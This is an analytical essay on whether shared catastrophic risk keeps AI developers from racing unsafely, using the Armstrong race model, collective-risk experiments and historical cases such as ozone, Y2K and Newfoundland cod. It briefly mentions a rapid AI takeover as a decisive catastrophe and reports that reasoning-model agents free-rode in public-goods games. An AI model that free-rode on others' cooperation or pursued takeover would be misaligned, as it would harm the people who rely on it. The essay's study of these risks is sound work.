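Armstrong and colleagues looked for Nash equilibria under three assumptions about what the teams know. If no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, all n teams choose the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

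- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s to it and a rival's victory is worth s(1 − e), so overtaking the rival gains it se. The expected benefit of the cut is ε × se/μ.
- If it would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The expected cost is ε/n.

Teams stop cutting when the benefit equals the cost, which gives

s = μ/(en)

The teams choose complete safety if μ is at least en, the level of enmity times the number of teams. With five teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the safety level s is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the same five teams take every precaution. A race can therefore be safe despite some enmity, at least when nobody knows who is ahead.

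If each team knows only its own capability, x, its safety level is

s = x/(en − e + 1)

until this reaches 1. The least capable teams cut the most. A weak team seldom wins, so a cut rarely makes it the cause of a disaster, but the same cut gives it a better chance of overtaking the others. With five teams and e = 1, a team with capability 2 chooses s = 0.4, and a team with capability 1 chooses 0.2. The formula doesn't work at exactly e = 0, where it implies that weak teams would cut safety even though they would gain nothing by winning.

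If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on Δ, the leader's advantage over the second team. If the leader's safety is s, the second team has to reduce its own to just below s − Δ to overtake it. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). These are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete. For example, if Δ is 0.3 and e is 0.5, the leader chooses s = 0.6, and the second team would get about 0.3 whether or not it competed.

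The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to races with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | No capabilities known | Each team knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Throughout the model, these races are safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, because a team that doesn't know its position can't tell when it is weak enough, or its rival close enough, to make cutting safety worthwhile. But it is sometimes safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than only their own. With two teams, μ = 0.5 and e = 0.25, the chance of disaster is 73% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if both capabilities are public.

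Adding teams usually increases the danger too, except when teams know only their own capabilities and skill matters a great deal. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. In that case, only weak teams cut safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

These percentages are not estimates of the real danger from AI. The model has a single race with one winner, no government, and teams that know exactly how much risk each cut adds. The risk it describes is decisive, because the disaster comes from the first powerful system. The model is still a useful test of the argument that developers will be careful because they would die too. Every team in it loses everything in a disaster, yet many cut safety anyway because doing so improves their own chance of winning. That reduces the other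 teams' chances, which gives them a reason to cut safety as well.

The model also makes Barnett's claim more precise. If everyone shares the benefits of AI whoever builds it, enmity is close to zero. At exactly zero, no team has a reason to cut safety. But a little enmity can matter if the teams know each other's capabilities. In that case, with five teams, μ = 2 and enmity e = 0.1, the chance of disaster is still about 12%. Barnett's claim therefore depends on developers being almost indifferent to losing, and a company that could go bankrupt by coming second is not indifferent.

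### Trapped or mistaken

A developer that thinks the risk is tiny may be mistaken rather than trapped. It would stop by itself if it learned the truth, so it doesn't need a treaty with its rivals. Another report about the danger won't stop a developer that already knows about it. The table shows three developers, each with a gain of $1 million and an L of $10 million. The true Δp is 20%.

| What the developer believes | Personal cost it expects | If it learns that Δp is 20% | If all rivals stop |
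|---|---|---|---|
| Δp is 0.01%, r is 0 | $1,000 | $2 million, so it stops | $1,000, so it goes ahead |
| Δp is 20%, r is 0.9 | $200,000 | no change, so it goes ahead | $2 million, so it stops |
| Δp is 0.01%, r is 0.9 | $100 | $200,000, so it goes ahead | $1,000, so it goes ahead |

The developer in the bottom row is the hardest to stop. Good evidence would correct its mistaken belief but wouldn't relieve the competitive pressure it faces, and an agreement among its rivals would relieve that pressure but still leave it complacent. A tax or stricter liability could change the incentives of all three, but legislators who shared the mistaken belief would have little reason to pass either.

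Developers' statements support both explanations. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly describe a race they can't safely slow on their own, and urge governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who understands how serious the stakes are. He sounds more like someone who feels trapped than someone who thinks the danger is small, although asking for restraint is much easier than practicing it.

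Elon Musk has given both reasons. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, from If Anyone Builds It, quotes him saying in 2025 that he had held back on AI until he realized "it's happening whether I do it or not". He also said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, and that if it wasn't, he would at least like to be alive to see it. The last remark suggests he values taking part for its own sake, which would count as part of G and doesn't fit either explanation very well.

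If Anyone Builds It argues that game theory explains only some of this behavior, and that people often hurt themselves through recklessness or self-deception. Thomas Midgley got lead poisoning from the lead he insisted was safe, and the rocket pioneer Max Valier died when one of his engines exploded. A less convincing example is Ronald Fisher, a statistician and smoker whose work others used to cast doubt on the link between smoking and lung cancer. He died of colon cancer, which the essay says is 39% more common in long-term smokers. That figure would put the chance that smoking caused his cancer at only about 28%. These few hand-picked cases show that personal exposure to a risk doesn't guarantee good judgement, but not how common such mistakes are.

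The same essay criticizes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for calmly putting the chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25%. Bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious failure over fifty years. The essay attributes this calm to AI researchers having become used to extreme risk and being too optimistic about their own plans. But Amodei's estimate covers AI as a whole, while the formula depends on how much one company's decision changes that risk. A chief executive could believe the risk is 20% and still think that closing the company would barely reduce it.

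Incentives can also shape beliefs. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that voters have little reason to correct their political errors, because one vote almost never changes a result. An employee who adds 0.001% to the chance of extinction is in a similar position. With L = $10 million, the expected personal loss is $100, which is hardly enough to justify spending an afternoon finding out whether the danger is real. Keeping whatever belief makes the job comfortable is easier. A chief executive has more influence and so more reason to find out, but also more to lose from an unwelcome answer.

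Developers may also honestly disagree about when to stop. Suppose five of them want to stop just before AI becomes dangerous, and each has a 10% chance of putting that point too late. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one goes too far. Barnett replied to a similar worry that, when a project is good for the world, the same spread of opinion helps it go ahead despite people who wrongly fear it. That is true, but a project that is wrongly delayed can still go ahead later, whereas a developer that mistakenly passes the point of no return can't undo the decision, and neither can its more cautious rivals.

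## Experiments with groups facing a shared loss

The race model assumes that every team calculates perfectly and cares only about its own payoff. Real people often do neither, which could make them better or worse at avoiding a shared disaster. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) tested this in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*, using a game in which a group must reach a target together and every member suffers if it doesn't.

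Six players start with €40 each. In each of ten rounds, a player can pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account, and nobody gets this money back. If the account reaches €120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a probability p, which the players know from the start, that everyone loses what they have left. A fair share is €2 a round, or €20 in total.

Suppose the group will reach its target only if a certain player pays an amount c. Paying leaves that player with 40 − c. Paying nothing leaves 40(1 − p) on average, because the group then fails. A player who cares only about money should pay if c is less than 40p. The table gives this limit for the three probabilities that Milinski and colleagues tested.

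| Chance of losing the money | Average kept if nobody pays | Most a player should pay | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | €36 | €4 | none |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | one in ten |
| 90% | €4 | €36 | half |

Missing the target made the groups in the 10% treatment richer, even though it makes them look like the worst cooperators. Reaching it would have left each player with €20 instead of an average of €36, so even a group whose members trusted each other completely would have chosen to miss it. At 50%, reaching the target and missing it paid the same on average.

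Only the 90% treatment was a real test of cooperation. Each player could expect to be €16 better off if everyone paid a fair share than if nobody paid, yet half the groups failed. They fell just short of the target, which is the failure that loses players the most, because they had already given up nearly half their money and then probably lost the rest. At 90% the players were in an assurance game. No player could raise €120 alone, so paying made sense only for someone who trusted the others to pay too, and a group could fail without its players being greedy.

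Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2017) repeated the 90% treatment with identical rules, and every group reached the target. In the same paper, *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, groups whose members started with anything from €20 to €60 also always succeeded, though the members did not share the cost fairly. The share of groups that succeed at 90% risk has therefore ranged from half to all, which makes the original result look rather pessimistic. A high enough personal risk does seem to make most groups cooperate, at least when everyone knows what the group has to do.

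### When nobody knows where the limit is

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) hid the threshold that a group had to reach to avoid a loss. They used a simpler game in which 400 students, in groups of ten, each made a single payment. A player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member was certain to lose a sum of money. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

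| Threshold | Loss for each player | Groups that avoided the loss | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 chips | €15 | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| 150 chips | between €10 and €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| between 100 and 200 chips | €15 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| between 100 and 200 chips | between €10 and €20 | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Players in the uncertain treatments knew only the range of possible values, and a computerized wheel chose the actual value after they had bought their chips. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not worsen groups' results, but when the threshold was uncertain, all 20 groups suffered the loss. Sixteen of them bought too few chips to have any chance of avoiding it, and the other four still had at least an 80% chance of losing.

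The prices explain most of this. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the other nine players have bought 135 chips, buying the last 15 costs a player €6 and prevents a loss of €15, so it's worthwhile. If the threshold could instead be anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip in that range reduces the chance of disaster by a hundredth, which is worth €0.15 to the buyer. Every chip also pays each player €0.05, so the buyer gets €0.20 for a chip that costs €1, while the group of ten gets €2. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore turns the assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma, in which the players would all gain if everyone bought expensive chips, but each does better by leaving that to the others.

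When the students knew the threshold, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged, but when the threshold was uncertain and the loss was fixed, 82% bought fewer. They could communicate equally well in both cases, so communication alone was not enough to make them keep their pledges.

In a follow-up, the same two economists narrowed the range of possible thresholds. When it ran from 145 to 155 chips, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe, and the other six had some chance of avoiding disaster. With a range of 140 to 160, no group avoided it. The theory puts the limit at a range of about 16 chips, because a wider range makes each expensive chip worth less to the buyer than its price.

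This weakens the hope that fear of a point of no return will restrain AI developers, since nobody knows to within 10%, or even a factor of ten, how much AI a society can safely absorb. But the limit of 16 chips applies when each player stands to lose only €15. If each stood to lose €95, an expensive chip would be worth €1 to its buyer even with thresholds ranging from 100 to 200, and universal cooperation would again be stable. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore does less damage when each person would lose far more in the catastrophe than they give up through restraint. Extinction may be a large enough loss for some developers, but a gradual loss of political influence probably isn't, because a wealthy executive would feel little of it.

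*Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews these experiments and reports that groups cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold. When there is a threshold, the last few payments can prevent the whole loss. If the damage just grows a little with each missing payment, no single payment matters much to the person who makes it. *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change* (Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues, 2011) adds that gradual effects may give useful early warning but also make free-riding worse. The argument that slow disasters are preventable accounts for the early warning but not the free-riding.

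### When the benefit comes later or goes to someone else

In 2013, Jennifer Jacquet and five colleagues separated the money players could pay in from the money they were trying to protect. Six players again had €40 each and a joint target of €120, but they immediately received whatever they hadn't paid in, even if the group failed. Each player also received €45 if the group reached the target, but had a 90% chance of losing it if the group failed. The Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013) gives the results.

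| What happened to the €45 | Average paid by a group | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| players received it the next day | €108 | 7 of 10 |
| players received it seven weeks later | €83 | 4 of 10 |
| researchers spent it on planting oak trees | €57 | 0 of 11 |

The seven-week delay is weak evidence that waiting undermines cooperation. The drop from seven successes to four could easily be chance, since even a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.18. Impatience also explains little. A player who pays a fair share in a group that succeeds ends up with €20 now and €45 later, while one who pays nothing in a group that fails gets €40 now and an average of €4.50 later. Paying is better unless the player values a euro in seven weeks at less than half a euro today. If the delay did reduce cooperation, it may have done so partly by making players doubt that the others would wait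 for the later money.

In the oak-tree treatment, by contrast, the players never received the €45, so each player's best selfish choice was to pay nothing, whatever the others did. The result is therefore evidence about the shared-stake premise more than about delay. It shows how well a group cooperates when almost all the benefit goes to people outside it.

That turned out to be about halfway. On average, each player gave up €9.50, nearly a quarter of their money, for trees that would mostly benefit strangers decades later. Jacquet (2013), in *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation*, notes that one of these groups collected €116. She saw some promise in this because the players were anonymous and couldn't reward or punish one another. Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, in *Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game*, found that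 appealing to people's wish to leave a good legacy made them more generous towards the future.

### Rich players, poor players and promises

Tavoni and colleagues gave unequal wealth to groups with a 50% chance of losing their money. They divided 240 students into 40 groups of six, and a computer made everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, every player paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and the other three paid nothing, so the "poor" entered the fourth round with €28 and the "rich" with €40. Players in some groups could also announce their intended payments twice during the game. The table gives the number of groups that reached the target.

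| | No announcements | Announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal wealth | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal wealth | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

Tavoni and colleagues conclude that inequality makes success harder and that communication increases it dramatically. The differences they found are in those directions, but with only ten groups in each condition, the evidence is weak. If inequality made no difference, a gap as large as five successes in ten against two in ten would appear about 17% of the time. The evidence for communication is somewhat stronger. Thirteen of 20 groups succeeded with communication and 7 of 20 without it, a gap that would appear by chance about 6% of the time.

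In the first round that players controlled, the rich paid an average of €3.17 in groups that went on to succeed and €2.06 in groups that failed. By the end, the rich and poor in successful groups had paid equal totals, while in failing groups the poor had paid about €18 and the rich about €13. Afterwards, 90% of the poor but only 62% of the rich agreed that the rich should have paid more. Another team asked players what they considered a fair contribution and found that groups would have missed the target if everyone had paid exactly that.

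Half of the equal groups without announcements succeeded, compared with one in ten groups when Milinski and colleagues used the same 50% risk. The computer's opening payments may explain the difference. A player who has already paid €6 has €34 left. Paying the rest of their share leaves €20, while giving up leaves an average of €17, so the player now has a reason to continue that they didn't have at the start. A rule that forces everyone to take the first few steps might have the same effect outside the laboratory.

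In these games everyone had the same chance of losing their money. An experiment from 2013 also made the poor players more likely than the rich to suffer the loss, and cooperation collapsed because the rich paid proportionally less when they were safer. To see how this can happen, suppose a hypothetical group needs €120, and three players have €60 each and three have €20 each. If everyone has a 60% risk of loss, preventing it is worth up to €36 to each rich player and €12 to each poor one, or €144 in total. If the rich have a 30% risk and the poor 90%, preventing the loss is worth up to €18 to each player, or €108 in total. The average risk is still 60%, but the group can no longer reach its target through self-interest.

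Unequal exposure may be harmless when wealth is equal. In a later experiment that varied only exposure, groups succeeded as often as before because the more vulnerable players paid more. Unequal exposure is dangerous when the people with the most to lose are also poorer, because they cannot afford to make up for what others fail to contribute. AI could produce this combination if the people who own the systems can protect themselves from lost jobs and weaker public institutions.

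### Games about AI

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game explicitly about a technological race. Two online participants repeatedly choose between Safe and Unsafe development, and each can see the other's previous choice, earnings and progress. A player's own risk of a setback can build up to at most 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment. According to the paper, falling behind drove participants to choose Unsafe.

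The race model also predicts that weaker teams will take more risks, so it's useful to see real people do it. However, we can learn little about shared disasters from the experiment, because a setback hurt only the progress of the player who took the risk. This makes recklessness more tempting for someone who is already losing, but gives the leader less reason to fear the other player's recklessness.

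Researchers have also run these experiments with language models instead of people. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) puts AI agents in the collective-risk game and measures how well they adjust to partners whose behavior is fixed. It cites earlier work in which models sometimes contributed the same amount to a public good even when it returned nothing, and other work in which reasoning models free-rode. Given these mixed results, the agents are poor substitutes for human players, and their behavior tells us little about the companies that build them.

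### What changes when the players are AI developers

Most of the players in these games were students. Barrett and Dannenberg listed 20 related studies, and all but one used students. A student who plays badly loses €20, far less than a developer who takes AI risk seriously fears losing. Bigger losses should encourage restraint, but a developer's profits are also bigger, and a single company's restraint may lower the risk only slightly. If so, the developer's position is closer to the 10% treatment, where paying cost more than it saved, than to the 90% treatment.

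The prize for coming first encourages racing instead. In the collective-risk game, a player who refuses to pay keeps at most €40 and takes nothing from anyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that a player who paid less than all the others also won €30. In the 90% treatment, a player who withholds a fair share and so makes the group fail would average €34, made up of €4 in remaining money and the €30 prize, compared with €20 from cooperating. But if the disaster can destroy the prize too, the average falls to €7, and cooperating is better again.

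A decisive catastrophe such as a rapid takeover would destroy the winner's profits along with everything else, but if the harm builds slowly and takes 30 years to arrive, the winner can spend the money first. Competition may do less damage than the example suggests, though. When one team added competition to the climate game, fewer groups reached the target, but the difference was not statistically significant.

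Developers would also lack information that the players had. In the version by Tavoni and colleagues, everyone could see after each round what each member had paid and how much the group had collected, so nobody had to work out the running total, which people often get wrong. A company can't see how much its rivals really spend on safety, and it has no figure for how far the world is from the target. Both gaps make cooperation harder, and the results of Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that not knowing the distance to the target is the more serious one unless the personal loss is enormous.

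Unlike the students, however, real actors can negotiate for years, sign contracts and punish those who break them. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that communication improved results even in culturally mixed groups. Communication did not change how genuine free riders behaved, but it helped cooperative players to keep paying when their group had fallen behind. Free riders may need penalties instead. Barrett and Dannenberg point to trade restrictions against countries that stay out of a treaty. A country that would lose more from the restrictions than it gains by free-riding will want to join if it expects the others to join, even if nobody knows where the danger begins.

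The number of players could make cooperation on AI easier or harder than in the experiments. Only two of the 200 students who knew the threshold bought far fewer chips than they had pledged, but each caused their group to miss it. If one player in 100 behaves like this, about 10% of groups of ten will contain at least one, and so will 63% of groups of 100. The handful of leading AI developers is a small group by this standard, and over several rounds the others might compensate for one defector. But a slow-building risk also involves the thousands of employers and public agencies that adopt AI. Some of them will certainly refuse to hold back, so any arrangement that covers them has to work without full participation.

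## What earlier slow-building hazards show, and where AI differs

The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, is probably the best evidence that people can stop a slow-building hazard together. Twenty-four countries and the European Economic Community signed it on September 16, 1987, and the rest of the world joined later. Far fewer governments had to agree to save the Newfoundland cod fishery, but it still collapsed in 1992.

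### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In the 1930s, manufacturers began using chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators because the alternatives were toxic or flammable. CFCs were later used mainly in aerosol sprays.

In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that CFCs would drift upwards intact until ultraviolet light broke them apart, releasing chlorine atoms that could each destroy ozone again and again. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007), a legal scholar's comparison of the ozone and climate treaties, describes how Americans acted on this forecast before anyone had observed any loss of ozone. Consumers quickly cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned CFCs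 from most sprays, at little cost.

European governments refused to follow, partly to protect their own producers, and Europe overtook the United States as the largest source of CFCs. The American ban had left most of the problem to governments that didn't want to solve it. In 1982, American delegates to international talks said that they would not have banned the sprays if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned.

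Three years later, the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning each spring and had fallen by 40% between 1957 and 1984. The discovery of this hole alarmed people more than the calculations had. NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026) puts the lowest reading at 194 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, in 1979 and at 124 in 1985.

DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, had called the hypothesis "purely speculative" in the 1970s. In 1986 it supported international limits. Sunstein suspects that DuPont was worried about its reputation and expected to beat foreign rivals at making substitutes, and CFCs weren't especially profitable. But DuPont would gain little if production moved to countries outside the treaty, so it wanted as many countries as possible to join.

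The United States went into the negotiations wanting a 95% cut in CFCs, while the Europeans wanted a freeze. They settled on a 50% cut by 1998. They signed before an expert panel set up by NASA confirmed in 1988 that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole. The treaty came 13 years after the hypothesis that CFCs destroy ozone, but only about two years after the discovery of the hole. In 1990 they agreed to stop making CFCs by 2000.

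The damage has lasted much longer because CFCs break down slowly in the atmosphere. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that ozone-depleting chemicals over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the hole. The 2026 hole was still the seventh largest in 48 years, partly because of unusual weather, and NASA expects Antarctic ozone to return to its 1980 level only in the 2070s. The treaty also exempts chemicals that factories use as raw materials, on the assumption that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that emissions of these chemicals are also slowing the ozone layer's recovery.

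Ozone loss did not reach a point of no return in the 1990s, but it might have later. In Axios' *Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"* (2025), the atmospheric scientist Laura Revell says that at the emission rates of the 1970s and early 1980s, people would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by the middle of this century. American officials in the 1980s expected a loss of only 15.7% by 2050 without controls. The two estimates may rest on different assumptions, but if Revell is right, the forecast that persuaded governments to act was far too mild. That would be the opposite of the error caused by sleepwalk bias, which makes forecasts too gloomy.

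### Making it expensive to stay out

The treaty's trade rules made it less attractive for a country to keep making CFCs while others paid for substitutes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Article 4* reproduces the original rules, which required members to stop importing CFCs and the other controlled chemicals from nonmembers within a year of the treaty's entry into force. The amended text, also published as UNEP's *Article 4*, sets the date at January 1, 1990.

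Members also had three years to list products that contained the chemicals, and one more year to ban imports of them from nonmembers. They had five years to decide whether they could also restrict goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. They promised not to subsidize exports of CFC technology to nonmembers. But a nonmember could avoid the import bans if it met the treaty's limits and submitted data to prove it.

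Suppose a treaty's members refuse to trade with countries outside it. A country saves $5 billion by staying out but loses $0.2 billion for each member that won't trade with it. If the treaty has ten members, the country loses $2 billion, so it stays out. At 25 members, it breaks even. At 100, it would lose $20 billion, so it joins. Trade bans can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which each country wants to join once enough others have.

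Duncan Brack reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the treaty's trade bans were meant more to get countries to join or to stop production from moving to countries that hadn't joined. Nobody can say exactly how much the bans contributed to universal membership, because poorer countries also received money and an extra ten years before they had to make cuts.

### Whether restraint paid even alone

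Sunstein argues that the United States would have gained from cutting CFCs even if no other country had done so. He relies on EPA estimates from the time of the treaty.

| | No controls | United States acts alone | Countries join the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to the United States | none | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | none | $21 billion | $21 billion |
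| Ozone loss by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone loss by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |

By these estimates, the United States would have gained about $65 for every dollar it spent acting alone. In the earlier formula for personal exposure, G was the $21 billion it could save by carrying on, and its own expected loss was $1,373 billion, so carrying on would have been foolish.

Most of the benefit came from preventing skin cancer. The EPA expected more than five million Americans to die of it by 2165 without controls, and about 200,000 with a 50% cut. A 178-year forecast deserves suspicion, and Sunstein admits that the EPA may have wanted the treaty to look good. But even if the EPA had overstated the benefits sixty-fold, they would still have exceeded the costs for the United States acting alone.

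The bottom row is more important for preventability. If the United States had acted alone, the expected loss of ozone by 2100 would have fallen only from 50% to 49%, because other countries' emissions were growing. Americans would still have been healthier for some decades, so self-interest was enough to start the response, but preventing the long-term loss required the other countries to join the treaty.

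Sunstein concludes that protecting the ozone layer was not a prisoner's dilemma, because important countries gained from acting alone. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion and the New York Times* (2019) describes it as a collective-action problem, in which each country lost more than it gained from its own cuts and free-riding was a real danger. Each description fits some countries. Britain earned a lot from exporting CFCs. Countries where most people have dark skin, which is less prone to skin cancer, had less to gain from the treaty, and many of them were poor. These countries had more reason to free-ride than the United States did, so other countries offered them money.

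The figures may also explain little of why the American government acted. *Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, objects that national totals of costs and benefits are a poor guide to political decisions. Sunstein's own account of the history partly supports this. The ban on sprays came nine years before the White House's economists finished their study, which mainly settled an argument between budget officials and the EPA. DuPont's change of position may have mattered just as much, since it removed the most powerful opponent.

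### A software fault, a fishery and the climate

The year 2000 fault, or Y2K, was the easiest of these problems to organize a response to. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would have read 2000 as 1900. A bank might then have miscalculated interest on every account. Programmers knew the exact deadline decades ahead, and owners could test for the fault by setting a computer's clock forward.

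Owners also kept most of the benefit of their own repairs. If a firm could spend $5 million to remove a 30% chance of losing $50 million, the repair would save it $15 million in losses on average, whatever other firms did. Owners depended somewhat on one another, because a working factory still needs electricity and suppliers, but large customers could demand proof that a supplier was ready, and no treaty was needed.

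Repairing the Year 2000 bug cost hundreds of billions of dollars by common estimates, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. The fault was real. An improperly repaired computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a child with Down's syndrome. Some people concluded that the danger had been exaggerated, especially as countries such as Italy had spent much less and had few problems. However, late starters could use fixes that others had already paid for, and many relied less on computers. Owners probably spent too much in some places, but nobody can tell how much.

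One government managed Newfoundland's cod for most of the important period. In 1977, after foreign trawlers had badly depleted the stock, Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 nautical miles and took control of nearly all the cod. During the 1980s, inshore fishermen complained that their catches were shrinking. Offshore trawlers still caught plenty because they could find the remaining schools with sonar, and government scientists relied partly on those catches to estimate how many fish were left.

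In 1989, scientists discovered that they had seriously overestimated Canada's northern cod stock. They advised cutting the annual quota to 125,000 tonnes, but the minister set it at 235,000 to protect jobs. By the time the government closed the fishery in July 1992, the spawning stock had fallen by more than 90% from its level in the 1960s. About 30,000 people lost their jobs. Cold water may have worsened the decline, and foreign boats fished the edge of the stock outside Canada's zone, but Canadian fishing caused much of it. Canada did not reopen the commercial fishery until 2024, with a quota of 18,000 tonnes.

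Those fishing communities had very high personal exposure. They lost their livelihoods, and some of them had asked for lower quotas. The outcome was far worse than in Moxnes's simulated fisheries, which ended only 15% below their best level on average. The difference may be due partly to the measurements and partly to a minister having to choose between certain job losses that year and uncertain ones later.

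People have had longer notice of climate change than of any of the other hazards, because a scientist first estimated the warming effect of carbon dioxide in 1896. Climate change also has the worst distribution of costs. Sunstein reports that, by prominent estimates, the 1997 Kyoto Protocol would have cost the United States far more than it gained, and might have left it worse off even if every other member had complied. Critics argued that such estimates undervalued the harm. But American politicians believed the treaty was a bad deal, and the Senate had voted 95–0 against an agreement of that kind.

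Magraw (2008) replied that Sunstein had underestimated another difference between the two problems, because a far wider range of activities causes climate change than ozone depletion, and it needs a far wider range of remedies. A few chemical companies could replace CFCs, but no small group of companies can replace coal power, petrol cars, cement and cattle. Efforts to limit climate change have still had some effect. Solar panels now cost about a tenth of what they did in 2010, and forecasters expect less warming than they did before the Paris Agreement of 2015. Fossil fuel emissions nevertheless reached a new record in 2025.

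| | Ozone depletion | Year 2000 fault | Newfoundland cod | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | theory in 1974, hole in 1985 | known deadline, and owners could test for it | poor catches near shore, but official estimates too high | decades of measured warming |
| Feedback delay | about 50 years | none for owners who tested | several years | decades |
| Who bore the harm | everyone, especially light-skinned people | mostly the owner of the faulty system | fishing communities | mostly later generations and poorer countries |
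| Who had to agree | the main producers, then nearly every country | almost nobody | mainly the Canadian government | every large emitter |
| Cost of a substitute | low | high in total, but small beside most owners' losses | high, because many villages had no other industry | high in the 1990s, now much lower for electricity |
| Result | prevention, after serious damage | very few failures | collapse | partial response, with emissions still rising |

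In both successes, the year 2000 fault and ozone depletion, the remedy was affordable and important actors gained from acting alone. The two cases had little else in common. Computer owners knew in advance when the year 2000 fault would occur, while CFCs did harm for decades before anyone noticed. The number of governments involved doesn't predict success, since one government failed to save the cod and nearly 200 are saving the ozone layer.

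Ozone depletion is also a counterexample to the Wilson Center's claim that slow threats seldom move people to act, though the ozone hole and the fear of cancer made the threat unusually vivid. But four cases are too few to separate the effects of five features. Without cod, the cases in the table could be explained more neatly by cheap substitutes and self-interest.

### Adams's list as evidence

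Scott Adams's list of averted disasters, quoted in the discussion under *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, includes US debt as well as famine, nuclear war and the end of oil.

Famine and oil shortages are the best evidence, because people clearly did something about them. Farmers fed a growing population despite the economist Thomas Malthus's warnings, and oil companies found new ways to extract oil. But both profited by selling what they produced, so, like the owners who repaired their own computers, they didn't have to make a sacrifice for strangers. One reader also objected that Malthus had predicted famine only if the population grew without limit, which it hasn't. Another pointed out that Adams had switched from debt to the deficit. The deficit was shrinking at the time, but the debt was still growing and has more than doubled since. The debt hasn't caused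 a disaster so far, but that doesn't mean anyone has fixed it.

A disaster that people prevented looks the same afterwards as one that was never coming. Suppose forecasters warn of 100 disasters, of which 60 are imaginary. Of the 40 real ones, people prevent 20, five fail to happen by luck, and 15 happen. Although 85 of the 100 disasters never happened, people prevented only half of the real ones, and that is the relevant figure for a real danger. The same confusion can make prevention look useless, as it did to some people after the Y2K repairs.

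Of these hazards, nuclear war is the most like an existential risk, and luck may be much of the reason it has not happened. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so, which another officer might not have done. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year since 1945, the world would have had about a 45% chance of avoiding one for 80 years. The absence of nuclear war is therefore weak evidence that the risk was low, and the weapons still exist.

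The historical record would also omit any disaster that killed everyone, because no one would be left to record it. If 1,000 planets each faced a danger with a 50% chance of killing everyone, about 500 would survive, and the inhabitants of each could truthfully say they had never failed to avoid extinction. Their record would be the same if the chance had been 5% or 95%. Near misses are more useful evidence because survivors can count them. Disasters that kill only some people, such as those caused by tobacco, are also more useful because people remain to record the outcome whether or not prevention succeeds.

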